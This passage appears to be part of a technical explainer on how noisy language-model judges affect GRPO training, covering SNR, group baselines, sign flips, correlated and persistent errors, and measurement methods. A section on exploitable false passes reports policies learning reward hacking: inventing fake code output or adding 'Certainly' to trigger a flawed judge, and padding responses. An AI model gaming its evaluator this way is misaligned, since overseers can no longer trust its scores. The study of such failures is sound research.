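At an SNR of 1, the probability is 0.67 for a group of two and rises towards 0.75 as the group grows. The table shows it alongside the other two measures. The last column repeats the calculation for an error-free judge, whose only mistakes come from which responses happen to be in the group.

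| Group size | One standard deviation from the group mean | All responses, against the group's true mean | All responses, against the policy's average | The same, error-free judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A larger group gives GRPO a more accurate baseline, the group mean that it subtracts from each score. This mean differs from the policy's expected reward by a random amount with standard deviation √((τ² + σ²)/G). At an SNR of 1, the standard deviation is τ for a group of two, τ/2 for eight and τ/4 for 32, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

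Scoring more responses doesn't reduce the error in each response's own score. With an SNR of 1, increasing the group from eight responses to infinitely many raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.75. Doubling the SNR while keeping eight responses raises it to 0.78. Larger groups help most when the judge is already good, because the baseline then causes most of the wrong signs.

### Leaving a response out of its own baseline

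Including a response's own score in its baseline may look like a flaw. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares it to being graded on a curve that includes your own mark. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a related training method, instead compares each response's score with the mean score of the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this baseline doesn't depend on the response being evaluated, so the estimated gradient is correct on average.

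But the signs are the same under both methods. A response's own score makes up 1/G of the group mean, so

score − group mean = (1 − 1/G) × (score − mean of the other scores)

*Le Critique* (2026) states this identity, and *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) derives it line by line. The factor is 1/2 for a group of two and 7/8 for a group of eight. Since it is positive and equal for every response in the group, it can't reverse a sign or change a ranking, and a different learning rate can compensate for it. The probabilities in the table therefore hold for RLOO too. If the method also divides by the standard deviation, the factor cancels. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardized RLOO advantages are exactly GRPO's. *What Broke & Why* accordingly tells practitioners to expect only a slightly cleaner run from RLOO.

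Even the policy's exact expected reward might not be the best baseline. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that the baseline with the lowest gradient variance is an average of rewards that weights each response by the squared length of its gradient. The ordinary mean can be far from this value when reward and gradient length are related. The table's fourth column measures agreement with one reasonable standard, but a policy could learn faster from a different one.

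### How often the group mean misleads

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, analyse the baseline as an estimate of the policy's expected reward. When the group mean is too low, it inflates every advantage in the group by the same amount, and a response that scores between the group mean and the expected reward wrongly gets a positive advantage. If the group mean is normally distributed around the expected reward, the baseline is too low in half of all groups and too high in the other half. The baseline's variance is larger in small groups. Garg and colleagues also describe it as more biased in small groups, but by their own derivation its expected error is zero at every group size.

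To check the analysis, they sampled 128 responses to each of 80 training tasks and took the mean of the 128 as the policy's expected reward. They then drew 30 groups of eight from each set. In nearly half of these groups, the mean was below this expected reward, whether the tasks were easy, medium or hard.

Garg and colleagues' remedy is to keep the baseline from falling below a fixed score that marks a minimally correct response. This also addresses their separate complaint that GRPO can reinforce failures. In one of their examples, a failed response scored −1 in a group whose mean was −1.125, so GRPO gave it an advantage of +0.125. Failed responses with positive advantages made up 18% of one batch from early in training. These are not sign errors as defined here, since the responses did beat their group's average. Garg and colleagues object to using that average as the standard, because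 they want failed responses to be treated as failures even when the rest of the group did worse.

The fixed minimum had mixed effects on accuracy. A model trained on coding tasks solved 90.1% of mathematics problems at least once in 16 attempts with the fixed minimum, against 88.8% with GRPO, but it did slightly worse on coding (87.2% against 87.8%). In groups of four, where the group mean is less precise, the new method overtook GRPO on unfamiliar tasks within 100 training steps.

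### Sign flips in MC-GRPO

In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) measured how a small group affects the signs. A language model produced 128 responses to each of 250 prompts, and Kim used the mean score for each prompt to assign each response a reference sign. Kim then drew 20 random subsets of two, four and eight responses and counted how often a response's sign in the subset differed from its reference sign. The test covered Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and two other models on Math-500, a harder set. In all three cases, the signs differed most often with two or four responses.

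These sign flips come from sampling the baseline, not from judge error. Each response has the same score in the subset as in the full set of 128, so only the baseline changes. If the judge had scored a response wrongly, the same wrong score would be used to compute both signs, and comparing them could not reveal the error. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measures sign flips that do come from the judge. It keeps the group of responses the same, scores it with differently configured verifier programs, and counts how many advantages change sign.

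For normally distributed rewards and an error-free judge, the last column of the table predicts wrong signs for 25% of responses in groups of two, 17% in groups of four and 12% in groups of eight. Kim's rewards take only a few values, which limits the possible errors. On GSM8K, a response scores 2 for an exact match with the correct answer, 1.5 for the same number in a different form and 0 otherwise. With only two possible scores, as in Kim's accuracy reward for Math-500, a small sample can never reverse a sign, because a correct response can't score below its group's mean and a wrong one can't score above it. The advantage can only become zero, which happens when all the scores in the group are equal. Unless Kim's optional reward for correct formatting separated the scores further, the disagreements on Math-500 must therefore be ties, which prevent the policy from learning from a group but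 don't push it in the wrong direction.

Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K in groups of eight and reversed the signs of a random fraction of the advantages in each group. Final accuracy fell as Kim reversed more advantages, and reversing 5% of them lowered it by about four percentage points. This is direct evidence that wrong signs harm training, at least for this model and task. The experiment probably overstates the harm from naturally occurring flips at the same rate, because Kim's reversals affected the best and worst responses as often as the middling ones, whereas noise mostly reverses advantages that are close to zero.

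Kim's method, MC-GRPO, uses the group's median score as the baseline. It samples one extra response so that the group has a middle member. That middle response has an advantage of zero, and the method leaves it out of the update. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B reached the following accuracies.

| Responses per update | GRPO | GRPO with one extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
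| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The middle column is a control that also samples an extra response but keeps the mean as the baseline and drops the response with the smallest advantage. It gains little or nothing, so the extra response alone doesn't explain the improvement. For the two-response row, Kim's main results list the MC-GRPO run with 3+1 sampled responses, while the control comparison lists the same accuracy under 2+1. If the main results are right, the control had fewer responses than MC-GRPO.

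Across five combinations of model and dataset, the median raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points with two responses per update and by 0.0 to 2.6 points with eight. This fits Kim's explanation that small groups suffer from poor baselines. Kim acknowledges that small groups also give the policy fewer chances to find a good response, so the gap between two responses and eight doesn't measure the harm from sign flips alone.

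Fewer flips may not fully explain the gain either. For three normally distributed scores, the median is a worse estimate than the mean, with a variance 35% higher. Kim argues for the median because it resists outliers, but it also changes which responses the policy learns from. If two of three scores are equal, the median is their shared value, so both responses get an advantage of zero and only the third affects the update. MC-GRPO also divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. That distance is zero in this example, so the divisor is just a small constant and the remaining advantage becomes very large.

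The scaling can't explain all of the improvement, because the median also helped DR-GRPO, which doesn't divide by any measure of spread. With two responses, the median raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 79.2% to 85.4%. But an update that ignores the majority and learns from the exception could outperform one based on the mean even if both had the same signs. Kim also notes that all these experiments use rule-based rewards for mathematics, so the results may not carry over to reward models or human preferences, whose scores are noisier.

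### When a training system ignores tied groups

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the groups that remain after a training system skips ties, where all responses have the same score and therefore zero advantage. They assume that each response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and that the policy answers the prompt correctly with probability p.

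Over all groups, the mean score equals p on average. Among groups without a tie, the average is higher than p for hard prompts (p below 0.5) and lower than p for easy ones. For a hard prompt, most ties are groups in which every response fails, so removing ties raises the average.

If p is 0.1, all eight responses fail in 43% of groups. The remaining groups have an average success rate of 0.176, so the baseline is too high by 0.076. The same calculation gives an error of 0.40 for groups of two, 0.19 for four and 0.02 for 16. When p is below 1/G, the baseline is too high in every remaining group, because each has at least one success and therefore a mean of at least 1/G.

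Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the average advantage of a correct response is 0.79, whereas its true gap from the policy's expected reward is 0.9. The first figure is 7/8 of the second because, at this group size, a GRPO advantage is always 7/8 of the leave-one-out advantage. The shortfall comes from including the response's own score in the baseline, and it doesn't change the sign of any advantage.

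The error in tied groups offsets the error in the others. In the 43% of groups where all eight responses fail, each response gets an advantage of 0 although its true gap is −0.1, an error of +0.1. The error in the other 57% averages −0.076, and the two cancel exactly when weighted by frequency. If a training system only skips the ties and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update for a prompt keeps its direction.

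Yang and colleagues checked for the bias directly and found only weak support for it. They chose 50 prompts from each of two mathematics datasets for which Qwen3-4B-Base had produced exactly one correct answer in eight attempts, then sampled 128 answers to each. The success rate was below one in eight for 24 of the 50 prompts from one dataset and 15 of the 50 from the other. So for most of the prompts, the rate in the group of eight was not an overestimate.

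Their proposed correction, HA-DW, compares a group's success rate with a running average from earlier batches and gives more weight to correct answers on prompts that look hard. With groups of eight, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% under plain GRPO to 48.7%. Doubling the group size to 16 under plain GRPO raised accuracy only to 47.0%. Given the argument above, the benefit may come more from the extra weight on hard prompts than from removing a bias. HA-DW also depends on accurate scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the scores on some hard prompts, its lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

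*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that rare correct answers get too much credit. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone high scorer a large advantage. For one correct response among eight, it is √7, or about 2.6, when the variance is computed by dividing by G. If the policy reached the right answer by luck, the update strongly reinforces faulty reasoning. Both claims can be true, because for p = 0.1 an error-free baseline and standard deviation would give a correct answer an advantage of 3.0, so 2.6 is too low by that standard but still very large. If the intended standard includes sound reasoning, giving a lucky answer full marks is a judge error, and a better baseline would reinforce that answer even more.

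### Whole rankings

For a complete ranking, more responses create more opportunities for mistakes. The expected share of pairs in the wrong order doesn't depend on group size:

expected share of inverted pairs = arccos(√ρ) / π

A group of size G has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. At an SNR of 1, the average number of reversed pairs rises from 1.5 in a group of four to 7 in a group of eight and 30 in a group of 16.

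The probability of a perfect order falls quickly as the group grows. With normally distributed true rewards and errors, the judge correctly orders a group of two 75% of the time, a group of three 44% of the time, a group of four about 20% of the time, and a group of eight well under 1% of the time. The judge's accuracy on a randomly chosen pair is the same in all these cases, so readers can learn little about a judge from the share of perfectly ordered groups unless they know the group size.

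### Picking the best response

Many systems need only the top of the ranking, because they generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. At an SNR of 1, that response is truly the best 75% of the time with two candidates, 64% with three and somewhat less than half the time with eight.

Its expected quality still rises. Let e_G stand for the expected maximum of G independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.42 for eight. The highest score in the group then lies, on average, e_G·√(τ² + σ²) above the policy's expected reward. Under the normal model, a response's expected true gap is ρ times its observed gap from that average, so

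expected true gap of the chosen response = ρ·e_G·√(τ² + σ²) = τ·√ρ·e_G

The table gives the results at an SNR of 1. All gaps are above the policy's expected reward, in units of τ.

| Group size | Average score gap of the chosen response | Its average true gap | Average true gap of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
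| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

The judge misses the best response more often in a large group, but a large group also contains more responses that are nearly as good. A judge with an SNR of 1 choosing from eight responses does about as well as an error-free judge choosing from four.

The chosen response's score tends to overstate its quality, because selecting the highest score favours responses with large positive errors. At an SNR of 1, half of the chosen response's lead over the policy's average is error at every group size. The overstatement grows with the lead, from 0.4τ for two candidates to about 1τ for eight and 1.25τ for 16. A developer who compared groups of different sizes by their top scores would conclude that the larger group improved the output twice as much as it did.

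These gains depend on the normal model. If the judge occasionally gives a very high score to an ordinary response, a larger group is more likely to contain such a response, which will then be chosen. As the group grows, the expected quality of the chosen response can stop rising, or even fall, while its score continues to increase.

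## What if the errors are shared, biased or all-or-nothing?

The probabilities so far assume that a judge's errors are independent across responses, unrelated to true reward and normally distributed. Real judges violate all three assumptions. Some violations help GRPO, but others can make a judge worse than a coin toss at ranking responses, even though it gives the same scores every time.

### Errors that the whole group shares

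In the second grading of the blue-sky responses, the scores were a point higher on average, and subtracting the group mean removed that point. To see how much this helps in general, split each error into two parts, ξⱼ = c + uⱼ, where c is the same for every response in the group and uⱼ belongs to response j alone. If any two errors in the group have correlation κ (kappa), then c contributes κσ² to the noise variance and uⱼ contributes the other (1 − κ)σ². Centring removes c completely:

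Var(ζⱼ) = (1 − κ)·σ²·(1 − 1/G)

effective SNR = SNR / (1 − κ)

A correlation of 0.5 therefore doubles the effective SNR. If the SNR is 1, the judge then orders 80% of pairs correctly instead of 75%. A correlation of 0.9 raises the effective SNR to 10, and the judge orders 90% of pairs correctly.

When all the responses to a prompt share the judge's error equally, correlation between the errors raises the effective SNR. Zheng and colleagues claim that correlation lowers it, and they list this among the reasons why real judges do worse than their formula predicts.

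### Errors that only some responses share

The claim can hold if the shared error affects only part of the group. Suppose a judge's length bias varies from prompt to prompt, and a group contains four long responses and four short ones. Every response has an independent error with variance 1, and the long ones also share an extra error b with variance 1. The group mean contains b/2, so centring leaves +b/2 on each long response and −b/2 on each short one. The variance of the group-centred noise rises from 0.875 to 1.125, and the effective SNR falls by 22%. If all eight responses had shared b, centring would have removed it.

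In that example the extra error also makes the judge noisier overall, but correlation can lower a response's effective SNR even when the variance of each error stays the same. If seven long responses have identical errors and one short response has an independent error of equal variance, the noise variance in the short response's advantage is 1.53σ², compared with 0.875σ² if all eight errors were independent. Its effective SNR therefore falls by 43%. The long responses benefit because their errors no longer affect their order relative to one another.

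Averaged over the group, the noise in this case is far lower than with independent errors. If the noise variance stays the same, correlation lowers the group's overall SNR only when the errors tend to have opposite signs, as when a judge overrates long responses and underrates short ones on the same prompt. Even then, the SNR falls by at most an eighth in a group of eight, because subtracting the mean never increases the average squared error.

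*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of verifier programs on responses in the same group. Putting this figure into the formula would wrongly suggest that the effective SNR doubles. The errors varied with the format of the answer, so a verifier may reject some correct responses in a group and accept others. Errors that occur together also need not shift scores in the same direction. When the score is pass or fail, an error lowers the score of a correct response and raises that of a wrong one, so a verifier that misjudged every response in a group with both kinds would reverse every advantage.

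Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, add that differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of the correlation. They also describe *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which directly compares shared and separate errors. Flipping all the scores in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within two points of the run without noise. Flipping only 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a tied group stays tied when all its scores are flipped, whereas flipping single responses creates differences between equally good ones, which dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges.

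### Errors that return on every scoring

A judge's error on a response can be transient, meaning it changes when the judge scores the response again, or persistent, meaning it recurs every time. Averaging repeated scores reduces only the transient error.

Zheng and colleagues give an example of persistent error. They ran their judges at temperature zero, a setting at which a language model always picks its most probable next token. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores to identical inputs, so its repeat variance was zero. But when they changed the order in which one travel plan discussed its three travellers, without changing the plan itself, the score rose from 3.5 to 5.5. Across all their rewordings of medium-quality plans for eight people, the variance of Gemini's scores was 1.67. An evaluator who only re-scored the original texts would have estimated that the judge had no noise.

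The amount of transient error also depends on settings that have little to do with the judge's competence. *LLM Judges as Raters* scored essays at a temperature of 0.7 and attributes between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, to that setting. Lowering the temperature to zero hardly changed how severe the judges were. Each judge consistently scored too high or too low, so averaging more repeats would have made its scores more precise without correcting the bias.

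In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the standard deviation averaged 0.095 points between two runs of the same judge and 1.439 points between five different judges. Some of the variation between judges may come from differences in overall severity, which would cancel out in a ranking. But the gap is wide enough that averaging repeated runs of one judge could remove only a small part of the error.

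Using several judges exposes some persistent errors, but not the ones the judges share. If k judges are equally noisy and their errors have a pairwise correlation of φ (phi), their average is only as good as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Choosing dissimilar judges doesn't solve the problem, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found shared errors even across model families and prompt styles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that if all the judges share an error that depends on the response, their scores and disagreements can't reveal it. Finding such an error requires an outside standard or further assumptions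 about the errors.

### Why re-scoring gives only an upper limit

Write the observed score as R* + b + e, where b is the persistent error and e the transient error. The stable part, R* + b, is what the judge's scores would average over endless repeats. Re-scoring the same responses estimates the share of the variance that belongs to this stable part, which we can call the repeat reliability. If the transient error is independent of everything else, the correlation r between the observed score and the true reward is

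r = √(repeat reliability) × (correlation between R* + b and R*)

The second factor can't exceed 1, so r is at most √ρ when ρ is the repeat reliability. If scores and true rewards are jointly normal, Sheppard's formula then gives

P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

With a repeat reliability of 0.9, the judge orders at most 90% of pairs correctly, and with 0.5, at most 75%. The earlier table gives the same percentages for independent errors, but here they are upper limits, which the judge reaches only if its stable scores rank responses exactly by true reward.

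*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a judge's reliability places no bound on its construct validity (how well it responds to the quality it is supposed to assess), or vice versa. But if reliability means repeatability and validity means correlation with the true reward, low repeatability does rule out a high correlation. A highly repeatable judge can still have any correlation with the true reward, including a negative one.

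Some statistics described as measures of reliability don't provide a ceiling on the correlation with the truth either. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20) measures how far the items on a checklist agree with one another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated a value of 0.5223 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no scoring error. Treating 0.52 as a repeat reliability would imply that even the reference verdicts, which are correct by definition, had a correlation with the truth of at most 0.72.

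### A consistent judge that prefers worse responses

Suppose a judge never changes its score, so its repeat reliability is 1 and the ceiling on its accuracy is 100%. It overrates elaborate responses, and in this group the elaborate ones are mostly padded and poor. Let the bias have the same standard deviation as true reward, τ, and a correlation of −0.8 with it. Then

variance of the scores = τ² + τ² − 2 × 0.8τ² = 0.4τ²

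covariance of score and true reward = τ² − 0.8τ² = 0.2τ²

r = 0.2 / √0.4 = 0.32

The judge orders pairs correctly 60% of the time. If we counted the bias as independent noise, the SNR would be 1 and we would predict 75%.

If the bias instead has 1.5 times the standard deviation of true reward, with the same correlation, the covariance becomes τ² − 1.2τ² = −0.2τ², r is −0.22, and the judge orders only 43% of pairs correctly. On average, the bias subtracts 1.2 points for every point by which one response is truly better than another. A policy trained on these scores would tend to get worse, while the judge would still appear perfectly reliable on re-scoring.

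The table gives the rate of correctly ordered pairs for other correlations, always without transient error.

| Correlation of bias with true reward | Bias as large as the spread in quality | Bias 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 90% | 88% |
| 0 | 75% | 69% |
| −0.4 | 68% | 59% |
| −0.8 | 60% | 43% |

A large bias does little damage if it favours the better responses, because it mostly exaggerates real differences. But the correlation between bias and quality can change during training. For example, a bias towards long answers may be harmless while longer answers are more thorough, then become harmful once the policy has learned to pad.

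### Pass or fail

Many training systems score a response 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A judge can then err by passing a wrong response (a false pass) or failing a correct one (a false fail). These errors depend on the true reward, since a judge can only underrate a correct response and only overrate a wrong one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with such a judge using Youden's index, a measure from 1950:

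J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

A correct response scores 1 minus the false-fail rate on average, and a wrong one scores the false-pass rate, so J is the difference between the two averages. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness, and negative for one that passes wrong responses more often than correct ones. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives the advantage gap, which is how much higher the average advantage of a correct response is than that of a wrong one:

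advantage gap = J / σ(p)

Here p is the share of the policy's responses that are correct, and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the scores in a large group, √(q(1 − q)), where the pass rate q equals the false-pass rate plus J·p. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong one, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η (eta) is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J determines the direction. When J is above zero, p rises towards 1. When J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and when J is negative, wrong responses take over. Noise that leaves J above zero changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, hence the paper's title. A KL penalty alters this, because training then settles at a mixture of correct and wrong responses whose proportions depend on J.

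A judge with 10% false passes and 10% false fails has a J of 0.8 on every prompt, but a pass from it is more likely to be correct on an easy prompt than on a hard one, and the reverse is true of a fail.

| | Half the responses correct | 5% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Passes that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Advantage gap, perfect judge | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Advantage gap, this judge | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Correlation of score with correctness | 0.80 | 0.50 |

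When 5% of responses are correct, true passes make up 4.5% of all responses and false passes 9.5%, so about two passes in three are wrong. The average update still favours correct responses, because a correct response is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one. But in a group of eight, there is a 38% chance that no response is correct and at least one passes. Such groups make up more than half of those that produce any update, and they reinforce only wrong answers.

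Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge, but their estimate ignores the change in σ(p). In the table, a J of 0.8 already halves the advantage gap on the hard prompt.

Real judges differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct responses and passed no incorrect ones, giving a J of 0.90. A language-model judge failed 16.2% of correct responses and passed 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of 0.50. If those rates held on a prompt with 5% correct responses, only 12% of the responses the language model passed would be correct. The rates would probably change, since they also depend on difficulty. In another study in the review, a judge working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter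 of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

### Testing the prediction about J

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipped the unit-test verdicts. They used groups of eight, no KL penalty and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False passes | False fails | Solved after training |
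|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes at zero, as the theory predicts. The evidence that noise doesn't affect the final result is weaker, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still well behind. Rad and colleagues take no position on where those runs would have ended.

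The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false passes do more harm than false fails. The advantage gap early in training explains this better than the late-training analysis Rad and colleagues use, which would favor false passes because it predicts faster final convergence for a judge that never fails a correct response. On a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, the large-group formula gives a gap of 1.56 with 70% false fails and 0.68 with 70% false passes. In groups of eight, where many groups tie, the modeled gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60. When most responses are wrong, false passes give many of them high scores, so the rare correct response stands out less.

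### False passes that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy cannot exploit random flips. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied persistent errors. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems with a judge that was accurate except for one deliberate flaw. In one version, the judge passed any response that contained the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, against 85.6% with an accurate judge, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

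J could not be negative in these runs because a judge with this flaw passes every correct response, which makes J equal to 1 minus the false-pass rate. The prediction fails because J averages over all wrong responses, while the policy can shift towards the ones that always pass. As those responses become more common, the false-pass rate approaches 1 and J approaches zero, until the scores no longer distinguish right from wrong. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* allows the error rates to change over time, but the experiments kept them constant.

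A judge that makes few false passes at the start of training can still lead to poor results. Egashira and colleagues tried a judge that accepted any answer within a certain distance above or below the right one, and the model's accuracy levelled off. They then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on one side only. This judge made fewer false passes at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

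False fails were much less dangerous than false passes, even when they were persistent and nearly universal. One judge failed every answer written in English, so its false-fail rate began close to 100%. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it would have with an accurate judge. A policy can get around false fails by finding another way to be correct, but it has no incentive to do so when false passes reward its wrong answers.

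### Ties and extreme errors

A coarse scale creates persistent error even if the judge is otherwise perfect. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 7.4, 6.6, 6.6 and 6.4, and the judge rounds to whole points. The scores are 7, 7, 7 and 6. The mean is 6.75 before and after rounding, so the two responses at 6.6 are below average but get advantages of +0.25. The judge would give the same scores every time, so re-scoring would not reveal the two sign errors.

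When several responses tie for the top score, the system also needs another rule to choose one. A rule such as "take the first" adds error whenever the order of the responses is related to their quality.

Noise variance is a poor guide to ranking accuracy when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose true rewards have a variance of 1 and a judge's errors usually have a variance of 0.25, but 2% of the time the judge also adds eight points by mistake. The total noise variance is about 1.5, so the SNR is about 0.67, and the normal formula predicts that the judge orders 72% of pairs correctly. It actually orders 84% correctly, because most pairs don't contain one of the rare mistakes.

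The same mistakes are more serious for GRPO and for choosing the best response. About 15% of groups of eight responses contain at least one. In such a group, the inflated response almost always ranks first, and its error raises the group mean by a full point. The earlier bounds for errors of unknown shape allow for this kind of failure.

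## How is the ratio measured, and what have measurements of language-model judges found?

A single set of scores doesn't show how much of its variance is signal and how much is noise. Scoring every response more than once can separate them. Differences between scores of the same response are noise, while differences between responses that recur each time they are scored count as signal, even if persistent error causes them.

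### Splitting the variance within a prompt

Suppose a policy writes four responses to one prompt, and a judge scores each response twice, in separate calls.

| Response | First score | Second score | Mean | Variance of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

To estimate a variance from a small sample, statisticians divide the sum of squared distances by one less than the number of values. This corrects for measuring the distances from the sample's own mean. For response 1, the squared distances are 1 and 1, and dividing their sum by 1 gives 2. The average of the last column, 1.125, estimates the noise variance.

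The four means have a variance of 4.0625, but this is too high as an estimate of the signal because each mean still contains some error. Averaging J scores divides the noise variance by J, so

signal variance = variance of the means − noise variance / J

Here that is 4.0625 − 0.5625 = 3.5. The estimated SNR is 3.5/1.125, or about 3.1, and the reliability is 0.76.

However, an estimate from one prompt is nearly useless. If the true rewards and errors are normally distributed, the F distribution, which describes ratios of estimated variances, gives a 95% confidence interval for the SNR of 0 to about 54. The eight scores could therefore come from a judge that can't tell the responses apart or from one that rarely makes a mistake.

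The remedy is to repeat the procedure on many prompts and average each variance across them. The table shows the interval, assuming the estimate stays at 3.1 and every prompt has the same two variances.

| Prompts | Scores needed | 95% interval for the SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 to 54 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.4 to 6.8 |
| 100 | 800 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 2.9 to 3.4 |

The evaluator should average the variances across prompts before dividing. With four responses scored twice, the noise estimate for a single prompt sometimes falls close to zero by chance, which makes the ratio very large. If the true SNR is 1 and the errors are normal, the single-prompt ratios average 2.5, and adding prompts doesn't correct this. The signal estimate can also be negative, as happens on about half of the prompts for a judge whose stable scores are all equal. Replacing the negative values with zero before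 averaging would make that judge appear to detect differences that it can't.

The best number of times to score each response depends on the SNR. With a total of 800 scores, an evaluator could use 100 prompts with four responses each and score every response twice, or use 50 prompts and score every response four times. If the true SNR is 0.25, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.08 with two scores per response and 0.06 with four. If the true SNR is 4, using more prompts is slightly better, because the standard error is about 0.49 with two scores per response and 0.55 with four.

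The SNR also depends on whether the judge scores the responses separately or together. In the example, the second scores are 1.25 points higher on average. The judge scored each response in a separate call, so "first" and "second" are arbitrary labels and the difference is ordinary error. If the judge had instead scored all four responses together in one call and then again in another, the shift would be an error shared by the whole group, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the mean. Removing the shift from the calculation lowers the noise variance to 0.46, raises the signal variance to 3.83 and gives an SNR of 8.4. The evaluator therefore has to call the judge in the same way the training system will.

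### Measuring the noise in advantages

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, derive the same estimator from the variance of the advantages. Thomson is a family of language models that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and journalistic work by further training openly available models. Part of this training uses language-model judges and group-relative advantages.

Their procedure begins with a fixed set of prompts and responses. The judge scores every response several times under identical settings, and the average variance among the scores for one response is the re-scoring variance. Training will use only one score per response, so averaging the repeated scores would hide some of the noise that the policy will encounter. Chen and colleagues therefore consider what happens if they pick one of the recorded scores at random for each response and subtract the group mean. They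 calculate the expected variance of the resulting advantages and then apply the formula

SNR = advantage variance / re-scoring variance − 1

The advantage variance contains both signal and noise. Dividing it by the noise gives the SNR plus 1, so subtracting 1 leaves the SNR.

In the worked example, there are 16 ways to pick one score for each response. The advantage variance averages 4.625 across them, which is the sum of the signal and noise variances found earlier. Dividing this by the noise variance, 1.125, and subtracting 1 gives 3.11 again. The two methods agree for any set of scores because their formulas are algebraically identical.

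Chen and colleagues define their SNR as the square root of this ratio, so they would report 1.76 for the example.

The developers use the ratio to screen reward designs. Legal and tax experts set the standard that the judges should follow but can't review every change to a grading prompt. The developers therefore re-estimate the ratio when they change the judge model, its instructions, the amount of reasoning it does or the number of criteria it checks in one call. They reject designs in which random re-scoring error dominates the apparent differences between responses. They don't try to maximize the ratio, and they still compare the remaining designs with expert judgments.

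That comparison is needed because re-scoring can't reveal persistent error. Chen and colleagues write that the estimate averages zero for a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality, but this is true only if the scores are random from one call to the next.

### Rewriting responses without changing their content

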